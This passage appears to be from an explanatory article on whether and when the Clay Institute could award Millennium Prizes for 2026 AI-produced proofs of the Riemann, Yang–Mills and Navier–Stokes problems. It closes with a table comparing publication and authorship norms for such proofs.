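The Riemann proof had not appeared in a refereed journal by 4 December, so the two-year wait hadn't begun, and under the ordinary rules the institute can't award the prize before December 2028. It can relax its conditions on where a solution is published if experts advise that the solution is probably correct. Grigori Perelman's case is a partial precedent. He posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture online and never sent it to a journal. Other mathematicians wrote out the details, and the institute offered him the prize in 2010, so the person who finds a proof needn't be the one who makes it understandable.

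Of the other two 2026 results, OpenAI's Yang–Mills existence proof is only half of what the prize requires. The rules call for a complete solution, which for this problem includes a proof of the "mass gap", roughly that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero. For Navier–Stokes, a proof that solutions blow up counts as much as a proof that they don't, but The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that the company won't claim the money. If the institute makes an award for any of these problems, it will give special consideration to whether the solution depended crucially on earlier published insights, and it can include the people who published them in the award.

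The two-year wait is a minimum with no maximum, so the institute doesn't have to set a deadline for explaining a proof. A prize committee can wait more easily than a journal editor, who has to accept or reject a paper.

The table sorts the rules by what they demand. Riehl's norm is only a proposal.

| Rule | Correct proof | Accountable author | Readable text | Understood argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
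| Leiden Declaration | Yes | Yes, a human | Suggested as an option | No |
| arXiv's 2023 policy | Left to the authors | Yes, a human | No | No |
| *Annals* policy on computer proofs | Yes | Not its subject | Yes, for the human part | By referees, for the human part |
| Yang–Mills committee | Yes, of the right theorem | Asks for fair credit | No | No, but it plans meetings |
| Riehl's norm | Yes, in Lean or similar | Not its subject | Yes | Only as far as refereeing needs it |
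| Mathlib's review | Yes | Not its main concern | Yes, as reusable code | No |
| Clay prize | Yes | Decides whom to credit | Yes, normally in a journal | Yes, as the institute reads its rules |
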